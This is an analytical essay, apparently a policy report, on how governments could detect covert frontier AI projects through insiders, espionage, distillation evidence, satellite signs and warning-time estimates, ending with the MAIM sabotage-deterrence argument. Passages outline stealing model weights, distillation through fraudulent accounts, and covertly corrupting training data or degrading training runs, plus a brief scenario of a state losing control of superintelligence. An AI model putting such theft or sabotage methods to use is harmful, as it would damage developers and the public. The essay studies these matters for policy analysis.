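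A foreign buyer normally examines a company's technology and accounts before buying it and employs its staff afterward. Those employees can then talk to foreign colleagues as part of their work, and some may later describe their former competitors. If Chinese startups can no longer be sold to American companies, American officials lose these contacts, even if their spying is as good as before.

Travel limits affect open-source tracking less directly. Analysts could once treat a scientist's sudden absence from foreign conferences as a possible sign of secret work. Once hundreds of commercial researchers need permits to travel, an absence may mean only that an official refused a permit. But a leaked list of who needs a permit would show a foreign intelligence service which people Beijing considers most important.

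According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested that the limits might force specialists with international ambitions to choose between staying in China and emigrating early in their careers. Someone who leaves at 25 can describe teachers and classmates but is unlikely to know what a leading laboratory is building five years later.

### What would make an insider talk

AI researchers are in several ways better potential sources than weapons scientists were. Many Soviet weapons scientists lived in closed cities and could not discuss their work even with colleagues in the next building. AI researchers in commercial companies meet competitors at conferences and often go to work for them. California, where several leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a rival. Zegart describes AI know-how as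 "the ultimate portable weapon" because so much of it is in people's heads.

These advantages are greatest in the open commercial industry. A government that moved 300 researchers into a guarded compound could impose the old rules on them, but it would first have to recruit them from a small community where people know one another. If a third of the candidates refused, hiring 300 would leave 150 people outside the project with some idea that it existed. Scher suggests exploiting this weakness with sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a covert project. A researcher who got a genuine offer would then have to wonder whether it was a trap. This is less of a problem for a state that can order its scientists to join.

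Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his proposed methods for finding covert projects, based on an informal comparison of costs and benefits. His model is the reward program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The program pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, protects their anonymity and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In the calculation above, a reward that raised *p* from 0.1 to 1 percent would increase the chance of exposing a 300-person project within a year from 26 to 95 percent. Nobody knows whether money would have such a large effect on people who risk prison or worse.

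The financial model does not transfer easily to espionage. The commission pays informants from fines, but a foreign government running a covert project would pay no fine, so other governments would have to fund the rewards and decide what a report was worth. The commission can also demand a company's records to check a story. An intelligence service often cannot, and a large reward could tempt another Curveball to invent a covert project. An informant on an AI project would be more credible with code, experiment logs or the address of a data center that satellites could photograph.

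Motive is a bigger obstacle to defection than money. Pasechnik was developing weapons that his government had promised by treaty not to make. No treaty forbids states from training frontier models, and most people in the field regard it as a legitimate and even admirable career. Some think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and might report a secret project for that reason. But researchers who believe their country is in a race may see secrecy as a duty.

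An international ban would change this by making the work a crime. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to then fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If the number of researchers fell in the same proportion from, say, 30,000, between 300 and 3,000 would remain. Intelligence services would have fewer people to watch. Those who remained would also be the most willing to break the law, or the most loyal to a government that ordered them to break it, so they would be less likely to inform on their colleagues than the average researcher is today.

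An agreement could also let inspectors question people, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher would extend that right to interviews with AI researchers and officials, and fund work on lie detection, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Search warrants may be more productive, because researchers need to write down their ideas and experiments, as Iraq's bomb designers did. But inspectors could search Baghdad for those records only because Iraq had lost a war.

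### When AI systems do the research

Human sources are useful only while a project needs people. Scher reported in June 2026 that frontier companies still relied on their engineers and researchers but were working to automate their jobs, and he expected this reliance to fall substantially within several years. A covert project currently needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do most of the research, it will need only chips and a capable model.

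If a project used AI to cut its informed staff from 300 people to 30, its chance of exposure in a year would fall from 26 percent to 3 percent, assuming *p* stayed at 0.1 percent. To restore the original chance, a reward would have to make each remaining person about ten times as likely to inform. Recruiting would also be easier, since a government could probably find 30 trusted specialists without approaching anyone likely to refuse.

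Automation can help an intelligence service by making research teams smaller. Each person in a team of 30 probably knows much more about the whole project than a typical member of a team of 300, so a single defector could answer questions about its capability and schedule as well as its existence. Pasechnik and Alibek, by contrast, were valuable because of their rank. But a security service can also watch a small team more easily, and a government can confine 30 families far more cheaply than 30,000.

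Scher points out that governments could monitor AI systems that do research more intensively than human researchers, because reading a model's work raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a person's messages. This would help inspectors with permission to see a state's computers. It would not help them find a hidden cluster, and AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people. The systems' instructions, code and results would still be stored somewhere, so a foreign intelligence service that could no longer recruit a human researcher would have to break into the computers that held them.

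## Spying inside AI companies and the theft that comes with it

AI developers keep most of what a foreign government wants to know about them in computer files. A job schedule shows which chips are used for which model, test reports record what the model can do, and planning documents give the date managers hope to finish it. The model's code and weights are also files. A spy who can read a company's internal network, through an intrusion or an employee, may therefore learn things that satellite images cannot show.

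Weapons programs also kept records that revealed their work, such as the bomb design papers inspectors found in Baghdad after the Gulf War. But an intelligence service can copy an AI company's files without leaving its own country, and it can copy newer ones every month.

Files can also settle disputes that physical evidence leaves open. If a telecommunications company says it bought its chips for a national cloud service, its job schedule would show whether customers such as hospitals and banks were using them. Plans give earlier warning than physical traces because developers prepare large training runs well before they start.

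Spying inside an AI developer is more likely than any other single source to reveal a project's existence, size, capability and schedule together. However, internal files do not record abilities the developer has not yet discovered, and a government could keep a covert project's computers off any outside network.

### How well companies guard their files

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a five-level scale of AI security from researchers at RAND, an American research organization. The first level stops amateur hackers, and the fifth would stop the most capable state operations, which can involve more than 1,000 people. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure its weights were safe.

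Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, that American agencies had not kept up with the threat. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's main intelligence service would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. They gave evidence mostly about China's motives and America's weak defenses, and little about how often spies have succeeded.

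Prosecutors have proved at least one theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Leon Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, according to *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the same committee. Ding had copied over 2,000 pages of Google's internal AI documents while setting up a Chinese company without telling his employer. A former CIA officer told senators that the engineer later used the technology to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*.

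Ding took documents, which are much harder to protect than weights. Two thousand pages of text come to about 6 megabytes, while the weights of a very large model take up about a terabyte, more than 150,000 times as much. If a company let only one megabyte per second leave its most sensitive machines, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy the weights but six seconds to copy the documents. Most of a developer's staff also do not need direct access to the full weights, as Nevo pointed out, but many do need reports and code.

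This difference makes tracking easier, because analysts can answer most of their questions from reports and test results. But algorithms are small files too, so a spy who can read a company's reports may also be able to steal its best methods.

### Klaus Fuchs and the missing plutonium

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was an exceptionally good Soviet source inside the American bomb project. Rudolf Peierls hired him in 1941 for the British bomb project, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Fuchs later moved to the American project and told Moscow how far it had come and how to build a bomb. In *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. Fuchs was one of the few who understood the whole process.

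Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, used this information to decide what to work on. He followed the Americans in working on both plutonium and uranium-235, according to the New York Review of Books. He could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and let them do their own research, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

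The Soviet Union still had no plutonium. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon* describes making the fuel as perhaps the greatest challenge in building an atomic bomb. Stalin ordered a crash program after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

The chairman thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. In the 1990s, when former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, Soviet scientists published the secret record to defend their own role. They admitted that the stolen information had spared them false trails but said it had left them many questions to solve. Even the highest estimate implies that the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 without Fuchs, so the estimates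 don't support the claim, made in a book review published by the CIA, that the 1949 test was the direct result of spying.

Fuchs's reports were also an excellent way to track the American program, but Soviet leaders made poor use of them and still felt no urgency on the eve of the first American test. The Carnegie Corporation of New York cites a KGB officer who blamed the doubts of Beria, the secret police chief.

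### What each stolen file is worth

A government can use a stolen file to learn about a rival's model, to build a similar one, or both. Suppose a government has 10,000 H100-equivalents and spies on a foreign developer that has 100,000. The developer is spending five months on a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Its methods are three times as efficient as the government's, so the government would need 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the model, which would take 150 months on its own chips.

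The spy first copies a progress report, which shows that the training run is three months old and should finish in two more. The government learns the project's size and schedule, and gets two months of warning. The report may also help it avoid an approach that the developer tried and abandoned, but otherwise brings it no closer to having the model.

After the run, the spy copies a test result showing, for example, that the model can attack a corporate network without human help. The government can then decide which of its own systems to protect first. It still cannot carry out such attacks itself, but its researchers learn that the ability is achievable, which helps them decide how to use scarce computing time.

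Next, the spy copies the developer's training algorithm. The government can now match the model in 50 months instead of 150. The algorithm also improves the government's tracking, because an analyst who knows how efficiently the developer uses its chips can learn much more from a count of them. But the government still has to gather data, run the training and wait, as the Soviet Union had to wait for its plutonium.

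Finally, the spy copies the weights. The government loads them onto its own chips, and this cuts the wait from 50 months to the time its engineers need to get the software running. If one copy of the model needs eight H100s, 10,000 H100s can run 1,250 copies at once.

The government's analysts can also test the model as thoroughly as CAISI tested DeepSeek's. They can train it further to remove its safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee says would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for one powerful Chinese open-weight model. To measure a rival's model as well as possible, a government therefore has to obtain the file that contains the model itself.

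Stolen weights do not include everything the developer knows. The thief may not know how to train the next model, and the developer still has ten times as many chips. These disadvantages matter less if the stolen model can do AI research, since the thief can then use copies of it to develop a successor. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights, so it may not notice the theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

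In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers it gets as a customer of another developer's model. The rival can acquire some of that model's abilities this way without entering the developer's network or seeing the original weights, but it still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

Distillation has many legitimate uses. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies routinely distill their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does to make its Gemini Flash models. Academics also use it in research. The dispute concerns Chinese companies that used false accounts to get around American developers' restrictions.

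The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of such attacks. In June, Freifeld (2026) reported a larger case in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
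|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign lasted from April 22 to June 5. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might make, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

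OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar accusation from the White House "pure slander."

In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI, described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

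That last claim is harder to establish than the copying itself. The agencies say DeepSeek had copied GPT-5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3, and Anthropic shut off everyone's access during that period, so the copied data probably affected only the last stages of training.

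The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered a great deal, since 1,000 examples can sometimes be enough. Millions of exchanges could also have added little to a model already good at the same tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since it competes with these companies and argues that their copying strengthens the case for export controls.

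A developer that distills a rival's models can learn a lot about those that customers can already use, but nothing direct about those the rival keeps private. Distillation can also expose the copier. Anthropic learned about a foreign developer's unreleased work and priorities this way, without spying on anyone. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

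### Why a target treats monitoring as theft

Rivals could save a lot of money by limiting their weapons, yet they seldom agree to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an agreement requires monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

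Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the years after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, other governments could not be sure that its weapons programs had ended. The great powers had more success limiting large warships between the world wars because their spies could check compliance without inspections.

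Coe and Vaynman express the temptation to cheat in a formula. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, an agreement that relies on spying alone can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of keeping the agreement, which limits how much a cheater can lose. G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than after a failed agreement, and k is the cost of the effort.

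The more a government thinks it could gain from a secret lead in AI, the more often spies must detect cheating. If λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, they must detect it at least a third of the time. If G rises to 80, they must detect it at least two-thirds of the time.

The formula treats τ as a fixed number, but a target that discovers a spy can lower τ. Access to an AI developer's files can let a spy steal the model, whereas a spy who counted battleships in a harbor could not take one home. A developer that finds an intruder in its files cannot tell whether the foreign government wanted reassurance about a training run, wanted the model, or was preparing sabotage. The spying government has no good way to prove that it read only the progress reports.

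The developer's safest response is to assume theft and restrict access to information. It can give fewer employees access, move its most important work to isolated computers and tell its own government less. If this reduces τ from 50 percent to 20 percent in the example with a G of 50, spying that could sustain an agreement before the discovery becomes too weak to do so, even though neither government has broken the agreement.

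Coe and Vaynman note that publishing evidence of a violation can damage a state's ability to detect cheating later. To persuade other governments that a secret training run exists, an intelligence service may have to show them an internal file, and the developer can then work out from the file how it leaked.

Inspections carried out with permission can avoid some of this trouble, because the two sides can decide in advance what inspectors may see. States' resistance to such access varies over time. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book finds that political upheaval within a country, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

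### Open and closed countries

Spying also favors the more closed country. Fuchs reported from inside the American bomb project, while American analysts had to judge the Soviet one from clues such as shipments of calcium from Bitterfeld. Feith observes that employees of American AI developers travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors, which gives foreign spies openings. China has more power to restrict its researchers' movements and contacts with foreigners.

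The United States has one large advantage because leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so American officials can download what a Chinese spy would have to steal from an American company. They still lack the internal records that would reveal unpublished models and plans. The advantage may not last, since the House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

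An open country can reduce its exposure to spying, but the measures could drive away researchers. AI Frontiers cites figures suggesting that nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, so strict vetting could exclude many of the people American companies most want. Others might join a startup rather than accept the isolation that Los Alamos imposed. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that the civil rights advocate John Yang urged Congress at a House hearing in June to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" against Chinese espionage. Other participants warned that broad measures against researchers of Chinese descent would ultimately weaken American security.

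If both governments rely on spying, China is likely to learn more about private American work than the United States learns about private Chinese work. China could be reassured about American intentions while the United States remained suspicious of China's. China would also have more chances to copy what it found.

### Planted files

A government that spies also has to worry that the files it steals are fake, as Beria apparently did about the British report of 1941, which was genuine. A developer that detects an intruder could plant fake test scores or plans. It might use high scores to frighten a rival into an agreement, or low ones to persuade the rival that it had time to spare.

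Three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) already recommend a mild form of this deception, advising companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers. The altered answers would be less useful for training, and could also mislead a foreign government using them to judge the model. An analyst who saw a wrong answer would not know whether the model had failed or the company had altered the answer. A company that suspected the wrong account would give worse answers to an honest customer.

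Analysts can check some files more easily than others. A claim that a developer finished a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in five months implies a site of about 100 MW, which analysts can look for. They can test a stolen algorithm with their own experiments, although a small trial may mislead them, and they can run stolen weights to measure what the model does. A test score alone gives them little to check, and a plan for next year gives them even less. The files that reveal the least technology are therefore the easiest to fake, and a spy who wants to verify a rival's test score has a reason to steal the weights.

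## The record of tracking Chinese AI and the warning it gave

Whatever American spies have copied from Chinese AI companies is secret, so outsiders mostly judge American intelligence by how often officials seem surprised. Its record on Chinese AI is poor by that standard, but officials can say they are surprised for many reasons. For example, a government that expected a rival's progress might want to hide that it did.

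### DeepSeek before January 2025

The best-documented surprise involves DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay, lists signs that anyone could have noticed beforehand. Chinese journalists wrote glowing profiles of the company in 2023. They described its plan to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and its 1,950-square-meter office in Zhongguancun, often called China's Silicon Valley. SemiAnalysis, an American chip-industry research firm, published several articles about the company. By the fall of 2024, some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot.

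DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several tests, and within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

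Accounts differ on whether the American AI industry was surprised too. The Cipher Brief says many leading developers were. But Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, said on a Hoover Institution podcast that she was meeting with people from American AI companies at the time, and that they had been tracking DeepSeek and were not surprised at all. Her colleague Amy Zegart recalled the same about Stanford's computer scientists. All these accounts were given after the event, when nobody could check who had expected what.

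### A cheap training run and a large stock of chips

Much of the alarm was about money. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, while American companies were spending billions on data centers. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the full cost of developing the model.

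SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, some of them much slower than the H100. Training V3 took 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that number, for less than two months. This outside estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's own figure, because a company can own many chips and still train one model cheaply.

An intelligence service would have needed different evidence to establish each figure. Purchase records might have shown that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips and was a serious developer. The training run needed only about 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches start to fail, so analysts would have learned very little from a photograph of the building. They could have learned how efficient the training was only from DeepSeek's staff, files or papers.

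### Why Washington was surprised

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) reviews why governments fail to anticipate such surprises. A rival may deceive them, or analysts may dismiss signs of something they assume cannot happen. Leaders may be busy with other matters, and information may get stuck within or between agencies.

The DeepSeek surprise came more from a mistaken assumption than from deception, which probably played little part, since the company published its methods and released its models. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that DeepSeek overturned the belief that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, and they compare the shock to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Americans knew that satellites were possible but had not expected a country they considered backward to launch one first.

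Government rules may also have hindered analysts. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence analysts had to go through onerous procedures before contacting experts at American companies, because the agencies treated such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. This made it hard for analysts to reach the people best able to explain what DeepSeek's papers meant.

The public evidence suggests a failure of analysis more than of collection, since the material was available and at least some Pentagon staff knew of the chatbot. But the evidence doesn't rule out that analysts gave a correct warning and officials ignored it. The change of administration would have made such a warning easier to ignore. A dated classified assessment from 2024 would settle the question, but it could stay secret for decades, as the CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb did.

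It's also unclear what surprised the officials. An analyst could have predicted R1's abilities without foreseeing the cost of V3, the popularity of the app or the fall in American technology shares.

Hindsight makes the early signs look stronger than they were. A flattering profile and a large office are weak evidence, because many startups that never built a leading model had both. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that the search would have been very hard, and suggests that analysts could have started with local policy. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, ran China's largest program of "computing vouchers," which reimbursed developers for up to $34.2 million of computing a year. That would have paid for six training runs at V3's published cost. But it was small compared with American budgets, and an analyst who believed that only billion-dollar projects mattered would have dismissed it.

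### The surprises continue

After DeepSeek showed Americans that they had underestimated Chinese AI, they were tempted to overestimate it, as analysts had done with Iraq. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said he assumed that China's best AI was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so, according to The Washington Times (2025). His suspicion was reasonable, since developers often have unreleased models, but an analyst who always assumes this can never learn that it is wrong.

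American agencies nevertheless seem to have underestimated their rivals again. In June 2026 officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap faster than the agencies expected. That week the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years.

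The Japanese case would have been especially hard to foresee. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, claimed that its Fugu Ultra system could match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by dividing work among other companies' publicly available models. A developer that reaches the frontier this way does not need an enormous training run, so counting its chips would give no warning.

Nobody has published the forecasts that turned out wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies were off by two months or two years. The public threat assessments don't help much. In March 2026, intelligence leaders called China the most capable competitor in AI, which would have been true in either case.

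Four weeks after the Five Eyes warning, Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley as well, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying reports from Bloomberg and Axios, reported that an unnamed Anthropic executive had said the same week that Claude was 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking company Arena, said that people used to put Chinese open-weight models six to nine months behind, but that the gap might now be only two or three months.

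The first reaction to Kimi K3 was too strong, at least about its hacking ability. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

American AI companies have commercial reasons to follow Chinese competitors closely, and they employ people who understand the technology. If Kimi K3 still surprised them, it is harder to blame the intelligence agencies' mistakes entirely on poor organization, since part of the difficulty is in tracking AI itself.

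### How far behind China is

To judge whether the agencies' forecasts are improving, outsiders need a reliable measure of the gap between American and Chinese models, but the existing measures disagree. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and compares release dates, and CAISI does something similar but includes private tests. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on LiveBench, a public set of questions and tasks, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Stanford University's annual AI Index also compares scores, according to Business Today (2026).

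| Who estimated it | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Anthropic executive | July 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
| Ion Stoica | July 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May |

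The Stanford researchers concluded that the gap between American and Chinese AI had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026, when the Stanford figure was under 3 percent. An agency could therefore have judged the same forecast a success or a failure, depending on the measure it chose.

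A small difference in scores can also mislead. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. If those scores are success rates, the American model's odds of success are only 1.17 times as high. Yet only 3 of the 15 highest-ranked models on LiveBench were Chinese, and on CAISI's tests in April, the odds for GPT-5.5 were about 14 times as high as for DeepSeek V4. V4.1 Flash is newer than V4, which may explain some of the difference between the two odds ratios, but LiveBench could also contain fewer of the tasks on which the leading models differ.

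Measuring the gap in months brings another problem, which the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in December. The Chinese model has beaten the January model but not matched the July one, which suggests a gap of at least 5 months and at most 11. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 110 in April, which gives a gap of 8 months. scaling01 prefers to fit lines like this, as CAISI does.

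The gap can change quickly when either side releases a model. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's general index. American companies released stronger models in November. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An analyst who correctly reported in October that China had nearly caught up would have looked wrong six weeks later.

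In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) doubt that the gap is the right thing to measure and ask what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models. A developer that stays four months behind by copying might slow down when the leader does, whereas one that relies on its own research could overtake the leader. The two would look the same in every row of the table, so a government worried about being overtaken would have to find out how a rival's models were made.

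### Calculating warning time

The DeepSeek case shows how hard it is to say when a warning was possible. Warning time can be written as

W = C − S − D

where C is the date on which the rival has the capability, S is the date of the first usable sign, and D is the delay while an intelligence service collects the sign and works out its meaning. A sign is usable if a competent analyst could have drawn the right conclusion from it at the time. If W is negative, the government learns of the capability only after it exists.

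If a developer clears land for a new data center in month 0, opens it in month 24, and then spends five months training a model and three refining it, the model is ready in month 32 (C). Satellite pictures show a recognizable data center by month 6, and analysts need three months to find them and identify the owner. The government therefore gets 32 − 6 − 3 = 23 months of warning. If the developer instead converts an old factory in four months, as xAI did in Memphis, C falls to month 12. With a first sign in month 2 and the same three-month delay, the government gets 12 − 2 − 3 = 7 months of warning.

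Suppose a developer that already has enough chips discovers a better training method in month 0. It tests the method for two months, trains a model for two and refines it for one, so C is month 5. If it says nothing until it releases the model in month 6, and foreign testers need two weeks to measure the model's capabilities, W is 5 − 6 − 0.5, or −1.5 months. A spy who copies the first test results in month 2 could provide two months of warning if analysts need only a month to understand them.

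The Soviet bomb fits both patterns. American filters picked up radioactive debris five days after the test, and Truman announced the test 20 days later, so this warning came at best about 25 days after the test. But the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld had become known in December 1946, 32 months before the test. If analysts had taken a year to interpret them correctly, they would have had 20 months of warning. The analysts never understood what the shipments meant because they trusted a wrong figure for Soviet uranium reserves.

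| Case | From first usable sign to capability | Delay | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data center | 26 months | 3 months | 23 months |
| Converted factory | 10 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| New training method, with a spy inside | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| New training method, without one | −1 month | 2 weeks | −1.5 months |
| Soviet bomb, from debris | −5 days | 20 days | −25 days |
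| Soviet bomb, from calcium | 32 months | More than 32 months | None |

The AI figures are illustrations, but the order of the rows should hold for most plausible values. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the Soviet bomb came at least five years earlier than expected, but the July 1948 estimate they cite gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, so the error was closer to four years. Either way, American analysts had longer to correct a mistake about Soviet uranium than they would have to notice a new training method.

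How much warning analysts had of DeepSeek's R1 depends almost entirely on what counts as the first usable sign. If the 2023 press profiles count, analysts had more than a year. If the first usable sign was the release of V3, they had 25 days, minus the time they needed to read the technical report and work out that a reasoning model could follow. Analysts could have learned from the profiles that DeepSeek was worth watching, but only V3 showed how good its methods were.

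The long warning about a data center is less specific than the short one about a training method, but it gives a government more time to respond. Two months might be enough to fix software flaws in its most important networks, but not to negotiate a treaty or build its own data center.

### Deterrence by sabotage

"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," or MAIM, a policy described by Hendrycks and colleagues, depends on warning more than any other. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

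The argument is based on self-preservation. Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The state might be able to dictate terms to everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait. A state that knows this has little reason to start such a project.

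The sabotage would begin quietly. Insiders or hackers could corrupt the training data or degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Since training often goes wrong anyway, the developer might not suspect interference. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

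They argue that a rival would see the project in time. Satellites could easily observe a huge government project in the American desert. An intelligence service could spy on most AI companies, they say, with only an undisclosed software flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack. It could also follow the professional activities of a developer's scientists. Burying a data center for protection would, they estimate, take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. A site that takes two years above ground would then take six to ten below it, giving rivals more time to notice and disrupt the work.

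Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect spying to be enough on its own. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage can demand inspections, and the target has a reason to accept them if it wants to protect data centers that only serve consumers. Later, when AI development needs fewer chips or fewer large sites, AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival was breaking the rules. They call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

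The argument is stronger for a bid to dominate than for AI development in general, because a state trying to get far ahead of everyone probably needs the largest data centers, which are the easiest to find. It is also stronger when the leading developers are American, since they are more exposed to foreign spies. Gladstone AI, a company that studied security at the American laboratories, concluded in 2025 from interviews that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated all of them, according to The Washington Times. If that is right, China would have a good chance of detecting an American bid in time, but the United States has much less reason to be confident of detecting a Chinese one.

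### Arnold's objections

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2025, called MAIM a compelling framework with a critical weakness. States would have to observe each other's progress accurately, and he gives four reasons for doubting that they can.

He first objects that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because better methods can matter as much. The DeepSeek surprise partly supports him, but DeepSeek only caught up with models that already existed. Nobody has yet shown that a developer with few chips can get far ahead of the leaders, the outcome MAIM is supposed to prevent.

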